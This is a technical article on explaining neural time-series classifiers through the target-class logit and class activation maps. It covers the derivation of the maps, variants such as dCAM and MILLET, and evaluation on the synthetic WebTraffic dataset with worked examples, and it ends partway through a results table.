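# The target-class logit as a baseline explanation for neural time-series classifiers

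## What a target-class logit is and how it can serve as an explanation

A time-series classifier takes a sequence of measurements in time order and assigns it to one of a fixed set of classes. The sequence might be a brain recording to sort into sleep stages, sensor readings from a machine that may be faulty, or the path of a moving hand. Neural networks do this well, but a trained network returns only a class and a probability, without reasons. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) gives a medical example of why reasons matter. A prediction of "healthy" looks the same whether it rests on relevant clinical information or on a spurious feature that happened to go with health in the training data.

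Most explanation methods produce an attribution map, which gives each time step of the series an importance number for a given class. Attribution maps are also called saliency maps, heat maps or relevance scores, as Frick, Glüge and colleagues (2021) note in *Explainable Deep Learning for Medical Time Series Data*. They usually take extra computation, sometimes a great deal. A logit is the unnormalised score that the network computes for each class just before it produces probabilities. The target class is the class whose score one wants to explain, usually the predicted one. Its logit is already computed as part of the prediction, so it is a natural baseline, meaning a simple explanation that a more elaborate method should beat.

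### From a series to a probability

*Deep learning for time series classification* (Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues, 2018) describes a small dataset called GunPoint. Two actors either draw a replica gun from a hip holster, aim it for a second and put it back, or make the same motions with an index finger. Each recording is a list of numbers x_1, …, x_T that gives only the horizontal position of the right hand at each time step. The classifier has to predict from these numbers whether the actor used the gun or a finger.

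Wang, Yan and Oates (2016) proposed a suitable network, the fully convolutional network, in *Time Series Classification from Scratch with Deep Neural Networks*. It is simple and had the lowest error, sometimes tied, on 18 of the 44 datasets they tried. Its basic operation is the convolution, in which a short list of weights, called a filter, slides along the series. At each position, the network multiplies the readings under the filter by the weights, adds up the results and adds a constant. Three weights of one third each would give a moving average, but the network learns its weights, so one filter might respond to a steep rise and another to a plateau. After every convolution, the network rescales the values (batch normalisation) and then sets negative ones to zero (the rectified linear unit, or ReLU).

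Wang and colleagues stack three such blocks, with 128, 256 and 128 filters that are 8, 5 and 3 time steps long, respectively. The blocks preserve the length of the series, so the last one outputs 128 numbers, called features, for every time step. Each feature is computed from a window of 14 original readings.

Next comes global average pooling: the network averages each feature over the whole series, which leaves 128 averages a_1, …, a_128 and no record of when anything happened. A linear layer then gives each class c its own weight for each average and adds them up:

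z_c = w_c,1 · a_1 + … + w_c,128 · a_128 + b_c

This z_c is the logit. It can be negative or positive, and it has no unit and no upper limit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

The class with the highest logit also has the highest probability, so the prediction can be read from either. How sure the network is depends on the differences. The logit margin is the target class's logit minus a rival's, and dividing top and bottom of the softmax by exp(z_c) shows that the probability depends on the margins alone:

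p_c = 1 / (1 + Σ_{k≠c} exp(−(z_c − z_k)))

Take a problem with three classes, with the first as the target, and two series that produce the following logits.

| Logits | Target logit | Target probability | Margin over nearest rival | Log-odds of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 2, 0) | 5 | 0.946 | 3 | 2.87 |
| (9, 9, 8) | 9 | 0.422 | 0 | −0.31 |

A higher target logit can accompany a less decisive prediction. From the first series to the second, the target logit nearly doubles while the probability falls by more than half, and the network cannot separate the first two classes at all in the second series.

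The last column is included because "logit" has two meanings. Samek and colleagues use the word only for the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which is its older meaning in statistics, and call the network's raw output an unnormalised score. The log-odds equals the margin when there are only two classes, but depends on the scores of all the rival classes when there are more. Here "logit" always means z_c, which other papers call the class score, the pre-softmax score or the input of the softmax.

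Training does not tie a logit to a particular value. The usual loss function, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, point out that even software routines that accept logits apply a softmax internally before computing the loss. Training therefore affects logits only through the probabilities, and adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

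### Three uses of one number

A paper may use the logit in an explanation in any of three ways, each suited to a different question.

The target-class logit for the whole series measures how strongly the network scores the class. Samek and colleagues describe a classifier's output as an amount of evidence for or against a class. If a GunPoint recording gets a logit of 6 for "gun", however, a reader can't tell from that number whether the evidence came from the hand reaching for the holster or from the arm coming down at the end. As the table shows, the reader also can't tell how firm the decision was without the other classes' logits.

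Splitting the logit over time shows where in the series the score came from. In a network like the one above, averaging and weighting are both sums, so we can apply the weights before averaging and get a term for every time step. These terms form an attribution map without any further method.

Finally, the logit can be the quantity that some other method differentiates or perturbs. The question is then how the score would change if the series were different. Four families of method recur in the literature:

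- **Gradients.** The map is the derivative of the score with respect to each reading, which shows where a very small change would move the score most.
- **Integrated gradients.** This method starts from an "empty" series, averages the gradient along the straight line from there to the real series, and multiplies by the difference between the two. The resulting values add up to the difference in score between the two series.
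- **Occlusion.** One covers a stretch of the input, usually with a constant, and records how far the score falls. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced the idea for photographs.
- **SHAP.** This family approximates Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint payoff. Each time step gets the average change in score that it causes when it joins a subset of the other steps.

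For a linear score, these methods hardly differ. Let the score be 2x_1 − x_2, and let the series be (3, 1), with zeros as the empty series. Occlusion, integrated gradients and Shapley values all give the first step 6 and the second −1, which add up to the score of 5. The plain gradient gives 2 and −1, because it leaves out the size of the readings. Samek and colleagues prove the general version of this agreement.

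The methods can disagree on deep networks because these networks are not linear. Suppose the score is the larger of two readings, and both are 3. Covering either one alone leaves the score at 3, so occlusion gives both time steps zero, while Shapley values give each 1.5. Something similar can happen when a pattern that indicates the class occurs twice in a series and one occurrence is enough to produce the same score.

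When integrated gradients is used to explain the logit, its sum rule makes the map's values add up to the logit minus a constant for the empty series. Compared with the bare logit, the map adds only the distribution of that total over time. The computation required varies a good deal between methods. A gradient map takes a single backward pass through the network. On an image classifier, Samek and colleagues computed 5.8 explanations per second with integrated gradients, at 25 evaluations each, and 2.4 per second with occlusion.

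### Why explain the logit rather than the probability?

Researchers have explained logits since at least 2013, when Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman wrote *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, a paper on image classifiers. To visualize what a network trained on 1.2 million photographs had learned about each of its 1,000 classes, they started with a blank image and adjusted its pixels to raise the class's logit, with a penalty on large pixel values. They used the logit rather than the probability because lowering the scores of rival classes also raises the probability, so maximizing it might produce an image that shows little of the target class. In the table's second case, for example, cutting the rivals' logits from 9 and 8 to 2 and 0 would raise the target's probability from 0.422 to 0.999 while its own logit stayed at 9. The paper also differentiated the logit with respect to the pixels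 of a given photograph, which is the gradient method described above.

The argument is sound, but Simonyan and colleagues gave little evidence for it. They tried using the probability and reported only that the results were "not visually prominent", without any measurements. Their argument is also about depicting a class in general. Explaining why the network chose "gun" over "finger" for one recording requires comparing the two classes, so a fall in the score for "finger" is part of the answer.

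A second reason is that gradients of the probability shrink towards zero where the network is most confident. The derivative of a class's probability with respect to its own logit is p_c(1 − p_c), which is about 0.05 at a probability of 0.946 and 0.001 at 0.999. Lerma and Lucas identify this as a problem for Grad-CAM, which weights a convolutional layer's features by their gradients.

They still generally prefer probabilities. When the prediction is correct, the gradient of the probability alone captures the full effect of an input on the loss, whereas logits would require the gradients for every class. They would keep logits for methods that suffer from vanishing gradients. Preferring probabilities seems right for the question "why this class and not another?", but less compelling for the question "what in this series counts towards the class?". The margin is a reasonable compromise because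 its gradient does not shrink with confidence and it takes a rival class into account, though someone has to choose the rival.

Some attribution methods explain the logit and others the probability, sometimes within one comparison. Frick and colleagues report that their gradient methods differentiate the logit, while occlusion measures changes in the probabilities. Lerma and Lucas argue that integrated gradients must use probabilities to treat the network as a black box. Two attribution maps of the same series may therefore disagree partly because they explain different outputs.

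The choice also matters for testing. A perturbation test alters the time steps that a map ranks highest and measures the change in the class score. In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) measure the change in probability. In *TimeSliver*, Pandey, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026) differentiate the predicted class's logit to build their maps and use the same logit in their tests. They mask the 2% of time steps that a method marks as most harmful to the prediction and measure how much the logit rises. On brain recordings from sleeping people, it rose by an average of 0.26 with their own method and 0.16 with integrated gradients, both with standard deviations of around 0.2. If the other classes' logits did not change, a rise of 0.26 would multiply the odds of the class by about 1.3. But masking part of a series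 can change every logit, so the target logit alone is not enough to tell whether the model favours the class more strongly.

### Two meanings of "baseline", and a missing competitor

Much of the literature calls the empty series in integrated gradients the "baseline", an unfortunate name because the word has other meanings. *XAI-Units* (2025), a set of small tests for attribution methods, uses this name and sets the series to zero by default. *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (2026) calls it the "background" and describes an all-zero series as the default in most explanation software. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020) uses "baseline" both for this series and for the random rankings that serve as a control. Wang and colleagues use the word in a third sense when they call their network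 a strong baseline, meaning a classifier to beat.

Here, "reference input" means the empty series, and "baseline" means a simple explanation for other methods to beat. The choice of reference input affects the map. Baer and colleagues standardise their series first, so zero stands for the average value and the "empty" series is a flat line at the mean, which could be a meaningful signal for some classes. The bare logit needs no reference input, which is an advantage.

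No time-series benchmark appears to have included the bare logit among the methods it compares. Ismail and colleagues compare ten attribution methods with random rankings. Frick and colleagues compare seven. Baer and colleagues use plain gradients as their low-compute method and chance as the lower bound, and Pandey and colleagues compare their network with twelve methods and a random one. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) covers images, time series and tables, but evaluates only methods that attribute a prediction to parts of the input without looking inside the model.

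These benchmarks omit the logit because they rely largely on known-location tests, in which the experimenter plants the class's distinguishing feature in a synthetic series and records where it is. *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) is a software package for building such tests. It stores the location as a mask of ones and zeros, and all eight of its measures compare the mask with a value for each time step. The logit is a single number for the whole series, so these measures can't score it directly. Spreading it evenly over the steps would make every step tie, and with ties broken at random the ranking is no better than chance. Such a ranking would score roughly as well as the random method of Pandey and colleagues, which assigns uniform scores across time points and got between 0.08 and 0.35 on their four synthetic datasets, where a perfect map gets 1.

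Tests of this kind can compare the logit with other explanations only after it is turned into a map, either by splitting it over time or by differentiating it. Testing the logit itself would require a task about whole series, such as identifying which of a thousand recordings the network has probably misclassified, and none of these benchmarks includes one.

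## A convolutional classifier whose logit splits into a score for each time step

In the fully convolutional network of Wang and colleagues, weighting the last block's features before averaging them gives each time step a score. These scores form a class activation map, or CAM. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced the idea for photographs, and Wang and colleagues applied it to time series a year later.

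### Moving the weights inside the average

Let S_k(t) be the output of filter k in the last block at time step t. The block ends in a ReLU, so this output is never negative. In this notation, the pooled averages are a_k = (1/T) Σ_t S_k(t), and the logit is

z_c = b_c + Σ_k w_c,k · a_k

where w_c,k is the weight of filter k for class c, and b_c is the class's bias, a constant learned in training. Substituting the averages and swapping the order of the sums gives

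z_c = b_c + (1/T) Σ_t Σ_k w_c,k · S_k(t)

The inner sum has one value per time step. Call it M_c(t):

M_c(t) = Σ_k w_c,k · S_k(t), so that z_c = b_c + (1/T) Σ_t M_c(t)

M_c(t) is the class activation map. For any series and any trained weights, the logit exactly equals the map's average over time plus the bias, so step t contributes M_c(t)/T. Since the filter outputs are never negative, a step can lower a class's logit only through filters that have a negative weight for that class. Computing the map takes no second pass through the network, and a map for another class requires only that class's weights.

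Some published versions of the formula omit the 1/T factor, the bias, or both. Zhou and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both write a sum over positions where the network takes an average, and neither includes the bias. Zhou and colleagues set it to zero because it had "little to no impact" on accuracy. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues say that they drop the 1/T for simplicity. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, keep the factor but point out that rescaling the map for display removes it. That is true of a picture of one series, but both the factor and the bias are needed for the map to add up to the logit, and the factor also matters for comparing series of different lengths.

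A small example shows what the map adds. Take a network with two filters, whose weights for the target class are 2 and −1, and a bias of zero. Two series of four steps produce these outputs:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series A, filter 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Series A, filter 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Series A, map** | −1 | 7 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Series B, filter 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
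| Series B, filter 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Series B, map** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At step 2 of series A, for instance, the map is 2 · 4 − 1 · 1 = 7. Both series have a logit of 1. In series A, all of the positive evidence comes from one event and the other three steps count slightly against the class, while in series B the evidence is the same at every step. None of the network's outputs show this difference, because pooling discards the timing and keeps only each filter's average, which is the same in both series. Each class therefore has the same logit and probability for A and B, and the margin is the same too.

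### What the split depends on

If a network has a single linear layer after pooling, its weights and features determine a score for each time step, as derived above, even though the network doesn't output these scores. *SEA-Net* (Rehman and Mondal, 2026) argues that a network that pools before it classifies has no prediction for individual time points and so cannot report which of them drove its decision. That claim is too strong for networks with a single linear layer after pooling.

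They are right about networks that have a nonlinear layer after pooling. Suppose the network subtracts 1 from a filter's average and applies a ReLU to get the logit. Filter outputs of (0, 4, 0, 4) have an average of 2 and give a logit of 1. Removing either of the two events lowers the average to 1 and the logit to 0. Neither event produces any score without the other, so there is no unique way to divide the 1 between them. Subtracting 1 and applying the ReLU at each step before averaging doesn't work either, because it gives (0, 3, 0, 3), whose average is 1.5. Dividing the score would require an extra rule, such as Shapley values, which would give each event 0.5.

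The logit splits exactly into a sum of terms for the time steps, but the softmax is nonlinear too, so the probability has no comparable split. This is a practical reason to explain the logit in networks of this kind, regardless of the general arguments for explaining probabilities.

The logit can be split by time step without global average pooling. Draelos and Carin proved for image classifiers that a single linear layer is enough, even if it has a separate weight for every filter at every position, because multiplying each feature by its own weight still splits the logit exactly. The algebra is the same in one dimension. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues, however, write that class activation maps are possible only with global average pooling before the softmax, and *Cracking Instance Jigsaw Puzzles* (2025), a paper on classifying microscope slides from many small tiles, recommends variants such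 as Grad-CAM for networks without it.

Grad-CAM can go wrong in such a network because it averages a filter's weights over all time steps before multiplying by the filter's outputs. For example, if a filter has weights of 3 at the first step and −1 at the second, and outputs of 0 and 4, its true contributions are 0 and −4. Grad-CAM uses the average weight, 1, and gives 0 and 4, so it marks the step that lowered the score as evidence for the class. With global average pooling, a filter has the same weight at every step, so this error can't occur, and Grad-CAM matches the class activation map up to a constant factor.

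Using average rather than maximum pooling also affects what a network learns. Zhou and colleagues trained an image classifier called GoogLeNet with each kind of pooling. The two versions classified about equally well, with errors of 35.0% for average pooling and 35.6% for maximum pooling when only the top prediction counted. The researchers then used the maps to draw boxes around objects, and allowed five guesses at the class. Average pooling failed on 43.0% of photographs and maximum pooling on 45.3%. They argue that low values anywhere reduce an average, which rewards the network for responding to the whole object, whereas a maximum depends only on the strongest response, so the object's most distinctive part is enough. Gradient maps on the original GoogLeNet failed on 50.6%. These figures measure how well a map finds an object that people have outlined, which may not be the part of the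 picture that the network used.

### What the first time-series maps showed

Wang and colleagues published example maps for two datasets in 2016. The first, CBF, has three classes with distinct shapes, and their network classified every test series correctly. The map was high at a sharp drop for one class, at a sharp rise followed by a smooth decline for another, and along a plateau in the middle for the third. The second dataset, StarLightCurves, records the brightness of stars. Two of its classes look alike, and the map for one of them was nearly uniform.

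Two years later, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues drew maps for GunPoint, a dataset of hand movements with and without a replica gun. They used the fully convolutional network and ResNet, a deeper network with shortcuts that add a block's input to its output. Both networks end in average pooling and a linear layer, and both were almost 100% accurate. Both networks' maps were close to zero on the plateaus and high where the hand moved quickly. Earlier researchers had found that the short stretch that best separates the classes is where the actor lowers the arm, at around step 120. The maps highlighted this stretch in some recordings, but they also highlighted the stretch where the actor raises the arm.

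Ismail Fawaz and colleagues then examined Meat, which contains infrared spectra of chicken, pork and turkey, with 448 readings each. ResNet was 97% accurate and the fully convolutional network 83%. The fully convolutional network's maps were smoother, and for both pork and turkey they highlighted a bump near the end of the spectrum that the two classes share. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues conclude that ResNet is better because its shortcuts help it filter out such uninformative regions. The maps alone don't establish this, because a shared bump can raise both classes' scores equally and leave the decision unchanged, so a network may respond to it without losing accuracy.

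The researchers interpreted all of these maps by eye. In neither paper did they check the maps against a record of the time steps that determine the class, which later datasets such as WebTraffic provide. The GunPoint maps also show training series, and the researchers smoothed the maps for clarity. These examples do show that the maps can pick out plausible parts of a series. The architecture remains common. For example, *PRISM* (2025), a lightweight classifier for series with several channels, averages its features over time and passes them to a linear layer.

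### From features back to readings

The split is exact for the features of the last block, but people usually want to know which input readings mattered. Zhou and colleagues argue intuitively that each filter responds to some pattern within its window of the input, so the map shows where such patterns are. The map locates them less precisely when the window is wider.

Each filter of length K adds K − 1 readings to the window, so the window for the network of Wang and colleagues is 1 + 7 + 4 + 2 = 14 readings long. A peak in the map may come from any of these 14 readings, and a single faulty reading can alter the map at 14 steps. *Look Into the LITE in Deep Learning for Time Series Classification* (Ismail-Fawaz, Devanne and colleagues, 2024) compares this window with those of other networks that end in the same way. The window is 40 steps for ResNet, 114 for LITE (the paper's own small network)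 and 235 for Inception.

These windows can be longer than the data. RacketSports, a common benchmark of badminton and squash strokes, has series of only 30 steps, so a feature in the middle of a ResNet map may depend on the entire recording. The window only limits which readings a filter can use. The filter may rely mostly on a few of them, but the map doesn't show whether it does. Finding out would require differentiating M_c(t) with respect to the readings or perturbing them, which adds the computation that the map was supposed to avoid. Narrowing the windows may reduce accuracy, since Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues attribute Inception's higher accuracy on some long series to its larger window.

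The bias causes a different problem because it belongs to no time step. If a logit of 6 includes a bias of 2, the map accounts for only 4. Adding 2 to every value of M_c(t) makes the map average 6 and keeps the ranking of the steps the same. But it can also turn negative values positive, so a step at −1 would move to 1 and appear to support the class.

Batch normalisation also adds a learned constant to each filter's output just before the last ReLU, so a filter may have a positive output even where nothing happens in the series. In series A above, filter 2 outputs 1 at every step. If that output is only a constant, the values of −1 at steps 1, 3 and 4 do not reflect anything that happened there. Differences between steps are therefore easier to interpret than the sign of a single value.

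### One map for all channels

Many recordings have several channels. RacketSports has six, because its accelerometer and gyroscope each measure three directions. The first convolution normally combines all channels, so neither S_k(t) nor the map has a channel index. The map can show when a badminton smash differed from a clear (a high shot to the back of the court), but not which sensor recorded the difference.

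In *dCAM*, Boniol, Meftah and colleagues (2022) consider two ways around this. The simpler is to slide the filters along each channel separately and pool over both time and channels. The logit then splits exactly into a term for every channel at every step, which they call cCAM. But such a network cannot detect a pattern that involves several channels, such as two sensors peaking at once. Nor can any network that, like *PRISM*, combines the channels only after averaging over time.

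Their own method, dCAM, keeps filters that span all the channels and changes the input instead:

1. For D channels, the input becomes a stack of D rows. Each row contains every channel, in an order shifted by one place from the row before.
2. The network has a class activation map for each row. A high value means that this arrangement of channels produced evidence at that time, but doesn't identify the channel responsible.
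3. The researchers therefore shuffle the channels 100 times, run the trained network on each version, and record the average map value for every channel in every position.
4. If a channel's value at a given time is the same wherever it sits, the channel probably doesn't matter then. If the value varies with position, it probably does. The final score is the variance across positions times the average map value at that time step.

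Because of this last multiplication, the scores no longer add up to the logit. dCAM is a heuristic built on class activation maps. Each explanation takes 100 passes through a network, and the computation per pass grows with the square of the number of channels.

Boniol and colleagues tested the methods on synthetic series. In the easier task, one class contains two planted patterns, in different channels and at different times, and the other class has none. In the harder task, both classes contain two patterns and differ only in whether the patterns occur at the same time. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if a map ranks every planted point above all others. The table gives results for series built from StarLightCurves, with ResNet or its adapted versions as the classifier.

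| Task | Channels | CAM | cCAM | dCAM | Chance | Accuracy of dCAM's network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns present or absent | 10 | 0.07 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Patterns present or absent | 100 | 0.003 | 0.92 | 0.26 | 0.002 | 0.97 |
| Patterns simultaneous or not | 10 | 0.026 | 0.025 | 0.43 | 0.021 | 1.00 |
| Patterns simultaneous or not | 40 | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.58 |
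| Patterns simultaneous or not | 100 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.56 |

The ordinary map's low scores are little evidence that it gets the timing wrong. Boniol and colleagues copied the map to every channel, so even if it had found the right times perfectly, only about one in ten of the highlighted points would have been in the right channel. It could therefore score at most about 0.1 on the first row, which is not far above its actual score of 0.07. The test does show that the map lacks information about channels, but that was already clear from its construction.

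When each channel can be judged on its own, cCAM is much better than dCAM and also keeps the exact split. When the class depends on a relation between channels, dCAM is useful, but only if the network has learned that relation. With 40 channels, its ResNet was barely better than guessing between the two classes, and the map was also poor. A plainer convolutional network was still 88% accurate with 40 channels, and its dCAM scored 0.20. The researchers suggest checking how many of the shuffled versions of the input the network classifies correctly, because a low share is a sign of an unreliable map.

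It is unclear how often this is necessary for real data. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Classification* (2023) reports similar accuracy for the original channels and for the same channels joined end to end into one long series, and questions whether the datasets require information from several channels. If they don't, the simpler split by channel may be enough.

### Rescaled maps and wrong predictions

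Published pictures seldom show M_c(t) itself. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues take the map for the class with the highest probability and stretch it to run from 0 to 1:

M′(t) = (M(t) − min M) / (max M − min M)

This rescaling makes the colours easy to read but discards the zero point and the scale. The map of series A, (−1, 7, −1, −1), becomes (0, 1, 0, 0). The map (−9, −1, −9, −9) gives the same result, although every step counts against the class and the logit, again with no bias, is −7. So does (1, 1.01, 1, 1), where the evidence is spread almost evenly. For series B the formula divides zero by zero. Rescaling can therefore remove the distinction between one event and diffuse evidence, which made the map more informative than the logit.

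*CoLaX* (2026), which calculates Shapley values for segments of a series, also scales its scores to between 0 and 1. These scores show the size of a contribution but not its sign, so a reader of the picture can't tell a segment that strongly supports the class from one that strongly opposes it. Printing the original minimum, maximum and bias next to the picture would preserve the missing information.

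Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues also used their maps to compare a correct and an incorrect prediction. Their data came from a camera that tracked 18 joints of people doing rehabilitation exercises. An expert had scored each recording from 0 to 100, and the network predicted whether the score was above 50. They show two recordings of one exercise that the network classified as well performed, one correctly and one incorrectly. The important time steps had a lower map value in the misclassified recording. They conclude that such steps score lower when the prediction is wrong, and attribute this to the map using the weights of the predicted class rather than the true class.

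That explanation doesn't fit the example. The winning class was "well performed" in both cases, so both maps use the same weights, and the difference must come from the features. If the researchers rescaled each map separately, a paler colour means only that a step was low relative to the peak of its own recording. Its unscaled value could still be higher than that of a darker step in the other map. One pair of recordings is also too little to show that pale maps indicate errors. A test would compare unscaled maps over many right and wrong predictions.

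A map of a wrong prediction is still useful if the reader knows which class it belongs to. The predicted class's map shows where the mistaken score came from, and is the natural choice in practice, when nobody knows the true class yet. Wang and colleagues drew maps for the true class instead, which for a misclassified series would show the evidence for the class the network should have chosen. To see why the network chose the wrong class, one can subtract the true class's map from the predicted class's map. The average of this difference over time, plus the difference between the two classes' biases, is the amount by which the predicted class's logit exceeds the true class's.

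## The WebTraffic test of per-step class scores against SHAP

A network with global average pooling computes its logit first, and the class activation map comes from splitting that logit afterwards. In *Inherently Interpretable Time Series Classification via Multiple Instance Learning*, Early, Cheung and colleagues (2024) reversed this order. Their MILLET networks score every class at every time step, then pool these per-step class scores into the logit. To test whether the scores identify the right parts of a series, they made WebTraffic, a synthetic dataset that records where each class's distinguishing feature is. Class activation maps and MILLET's scores both did far better on it than SHAP, but SHAP had only 500 samples to rank 1,008 time steps.

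### Labels for bags, scores for instances

Multiple instance learning trains a classifier when only groups of examples have labels. Each group is called a bag, and its members are called instances. Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2024) note in *TimeMIL* that the method is widely used on microscope images of tissue, where it can locate a tumour within a very large slide. For a time series, the recording is the bag and each time step is an instance. In GunPoint, for example, each label covers a whole recording, and nobody has marked the steps at which the hand's movement reveals the gun.

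In its standard form, the method assumes that a bag is positive exactly when at least one of its instances is. Chen and colleagues object that MILLET breaks this rule when there are more than two classes, and they treat such problems as yes-or-no questions, one per class. Early and colleagues don't rely on the rule; they assume only that the order of the steps matters. A single step in their maps therefore doesn't determine the label, as one positive step would under the standard rule, because its score is one term in an average and the other steps can outweigh it.

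### From step scores to a logit

MILLET keeps the convolutional layers of an existing network, called the backbone, and replaces what comes after them. The researchers used three backbones: the fully convolutional network (FCN), ResNet and InceptionTime, which applies filters of several lengths in parallel. As before, M_c(t) is the weighted sum of the features at step t for class c, b_c is the bias and T is the number of steps.

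Instance pooling adds the bias at every step and then averages:

z_c = (1/T) Σ_t [M_c(t) + b_c]

The map is the bracketed score, which is the class activation map with b_c added at every step. The two versions have the same number of parameters and, for the same weights and features, give the same logit and the same ranking of the steps.

The other formulas include an attention weight a(t) between 0 and 1, which a small two-layer network computes from the features at step t. Additive pooling scales the features before classifying them, and conjunctive pooling, which is the paper's own proposal, scales the step's finished score:

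Additive: z_c = (1/T) Σ_t [a(t) · M_c(t) + b_c]

Conjunctive: z_c = (1/T) Σ_t a(t) · [M_c(t) + b_c]

Early and colleagues' classifier is a single linear layer, so the two pooling formulas differ only in whether attention scales the bias. They nevertheless expected conjunctive pooling to be more robust, because its attention weights do not alter the classifier's input.

For both, the published map is the step's score multiplied by a(t). In the conjunctive case these are exactly the terms that average to the logit. In the additive case the score already contains a(t), so the map applies attention twice and no longer averages to the logit. Take two steps with M_c = (6, 2), attention weights of (1, 0.5) and a bias of 2:

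| Pooling | Terms averaged | Logit | Published map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance | 8, 4 | 6 | 8, 4 |
| Additive | 8, 3 | 5.5 | 8, 1.5 |
| Conjunctive | 8, 2 | 5 | 8, 2 |

The paper also tests attention pooling, an older method that averages the features with weights a(t) and classifies the result. With a linear classifier, the method's logit follows the additive formula, but the paper uses only a(t) as the map. That map is the same for every class and does not show whether a step is evidence for or against a class. Rehman and Mondal point out that even in the conjunctive map, all classes share one attention weight per step.

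MILLET makes other changes to the original backbones. It adds a positional encoding, a fixed pattern of numbers that marks each step's position in the series, and dropout, which randomly switches off features during training. Where a filter extends past the end of a series, MILLET repeats the last reading instead of filling in zeros, because the researchers found that zeros created a false signal at both ends.

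Under instance pooling, the positional encoding adds an amount to each step's score that depends on the step's position but not on the series. After averaging, these amounts shift each class's logit by a constant. The encoding can therefore change which steps the map ranks highest without helping the network tell one series from another.

### A week of synthetic traffic

Each WebTraffic series simulates a week of visits to a website, with one reading every ten minutes, or 1,008 steps in total. Traffic peaks in the evening and at weekends, and the series include random noise. The training and test sets each have 500 series, 50 for each of ten classes.

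One class consists of unaltered series. For eight others, the researchers picked a random window of 36 to 288 steps, or a quarter of a day to two days, and changed the readings inside it:

- Flip reverses the window in time, and Skew stretches one side of it while compressing the other.
- Noise adds random variation, and Average smooths it away.
- Cutoff replaces the readings with values near zero.
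- Wander adds a straight upward or downward trend.
- Peak and Trough multiply the readings by a smooth bump or dip.

In the last class, Spikes, each step has a 1% chance of a sudden jump up or down, so a series contains about ten spikes, scattered over the week rather than confined to a window.

The generator records which time steps it altered, and Early and colleagues treat all of them as decisive. For some classes, though, the network may need only some of these steps. It could recognise Cutoff, for example, from the sudden drop at the start of the window and the jump at its end, without using the flat stretch between them.

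### Two ways to mark a map

The paper scores each map with two measures that depend only on how the map ranks the steps, not on the size of its values.

AOPCR, the area over the perturbation curve relative to random, needs no recorded locations. Let O be the map's ranking of the steps of series X, most important first, and let F_c(X) be the network's logit for class c. The first part of the calculation deletes the steps one by one in that order and averages the falls in the logit:

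AOPC(X, O) = 1/(T − 1) · Σ_{j=1}^{T−1} [F_c(X) − F_c(X without its top j steps)]

The second part subtracts what three random orders R_1, R_2 and R_3 achieve:

AOPCR(X, O) = (1/3) · Σ_{r=1}^{3} [AOPC(X, O) − AOPC(X, R_r)]

To save time, the researchers delete 5% of the series at a time and stop at half, so each deletion order takes ten evaluations. The published values must measure the fall in the logit, because many exceed 10 and a probability cannot fall by more than 1.

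Suppose a series has three steps with scores of 6, 0 and 0, and deleting one step doesn't change the others' scores. The logit is the average score, 2.

| Place of the decisive step in the ranking | Logit after one deletion | Logit after two | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | (2 + 2)/2 = 2 |
| Second | 3 | 0 | (−1 + 2)/2 = 0.5 |
| Third | 3 | 6 | (−1 − 4)/2 = −2.5 |

If the three random orders are one of each, their values average 0, and a map that ranks the decisive step first has an AOPCR of 2. Removing a neutral step raises the logit from 2 to 3 because the same evidence then makes up a larger share of the average. In a real network, deletion also places previously separated steps next to each other, which can create jumps that no training series contained.

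A random ranking has an expected AOPCR of 0 for any network, because AOPCR is the ranking's AOPC minus the average AOPC of three random rankings. AOPCR has no upper limit, and doubling every logit would double it.

NDCG@n, or normalised discounted cumulative gain, does use the recorded locations. If a series has n decisive steps, the measure looks at the first n places of the ranking and gives more credit for places near the top:

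NDCG@n = [Σ_{j=1}^{n} rel(j) / log₂(j + 1)] / [Σ_{j=1}^{n} 1 / log₂(j + 1)]

Here rel(j) is 1 if the step in place j is decisive and 0 if not. The denominator is the best possible total, so the measure runs from 0 to 1. For a series of ten steps with three decisive ones, only the first three places count, and they are worth 1, 0.631 and 0.5. A map with decisive steps in places 1 and 3 scores 1.5/2.131 = 0.70, while one with decisive steps in places 2 and 3 scores 0.53.

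In a random ranking, each position holds a decisive step with probability n/T. The expected numerator is therefore n/T times the denominator, so the expected NDCG@n is n/T, or 0.3 in this example. In WebTraffic, the windows average 162 steps, so the expected score for a random ranking is about 0.16 for classes with a window and about 0.01 for Spikes. It averages roughly 0.14 across the nine altered classes. The measure is undefined for the unaltered class, which has no decisive steps.

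### What the maps scored

The researchers trained each network five times and averaged the five outputs. The table gives AOPCR first and NDCG@n second. AOPCR depends on the scale of a network's logits, so the methods should be compared within a column.

| Map | FCN | ResNet | InceptionTime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class activation map | 12.780 / 0.532 | 20.995 / 0.582 | 12.470 / 0.707 |
| MILLET, instance pooling | 12.841 / 0.540 | 23.090 / 0.584 | 13.192 / 0.704 |
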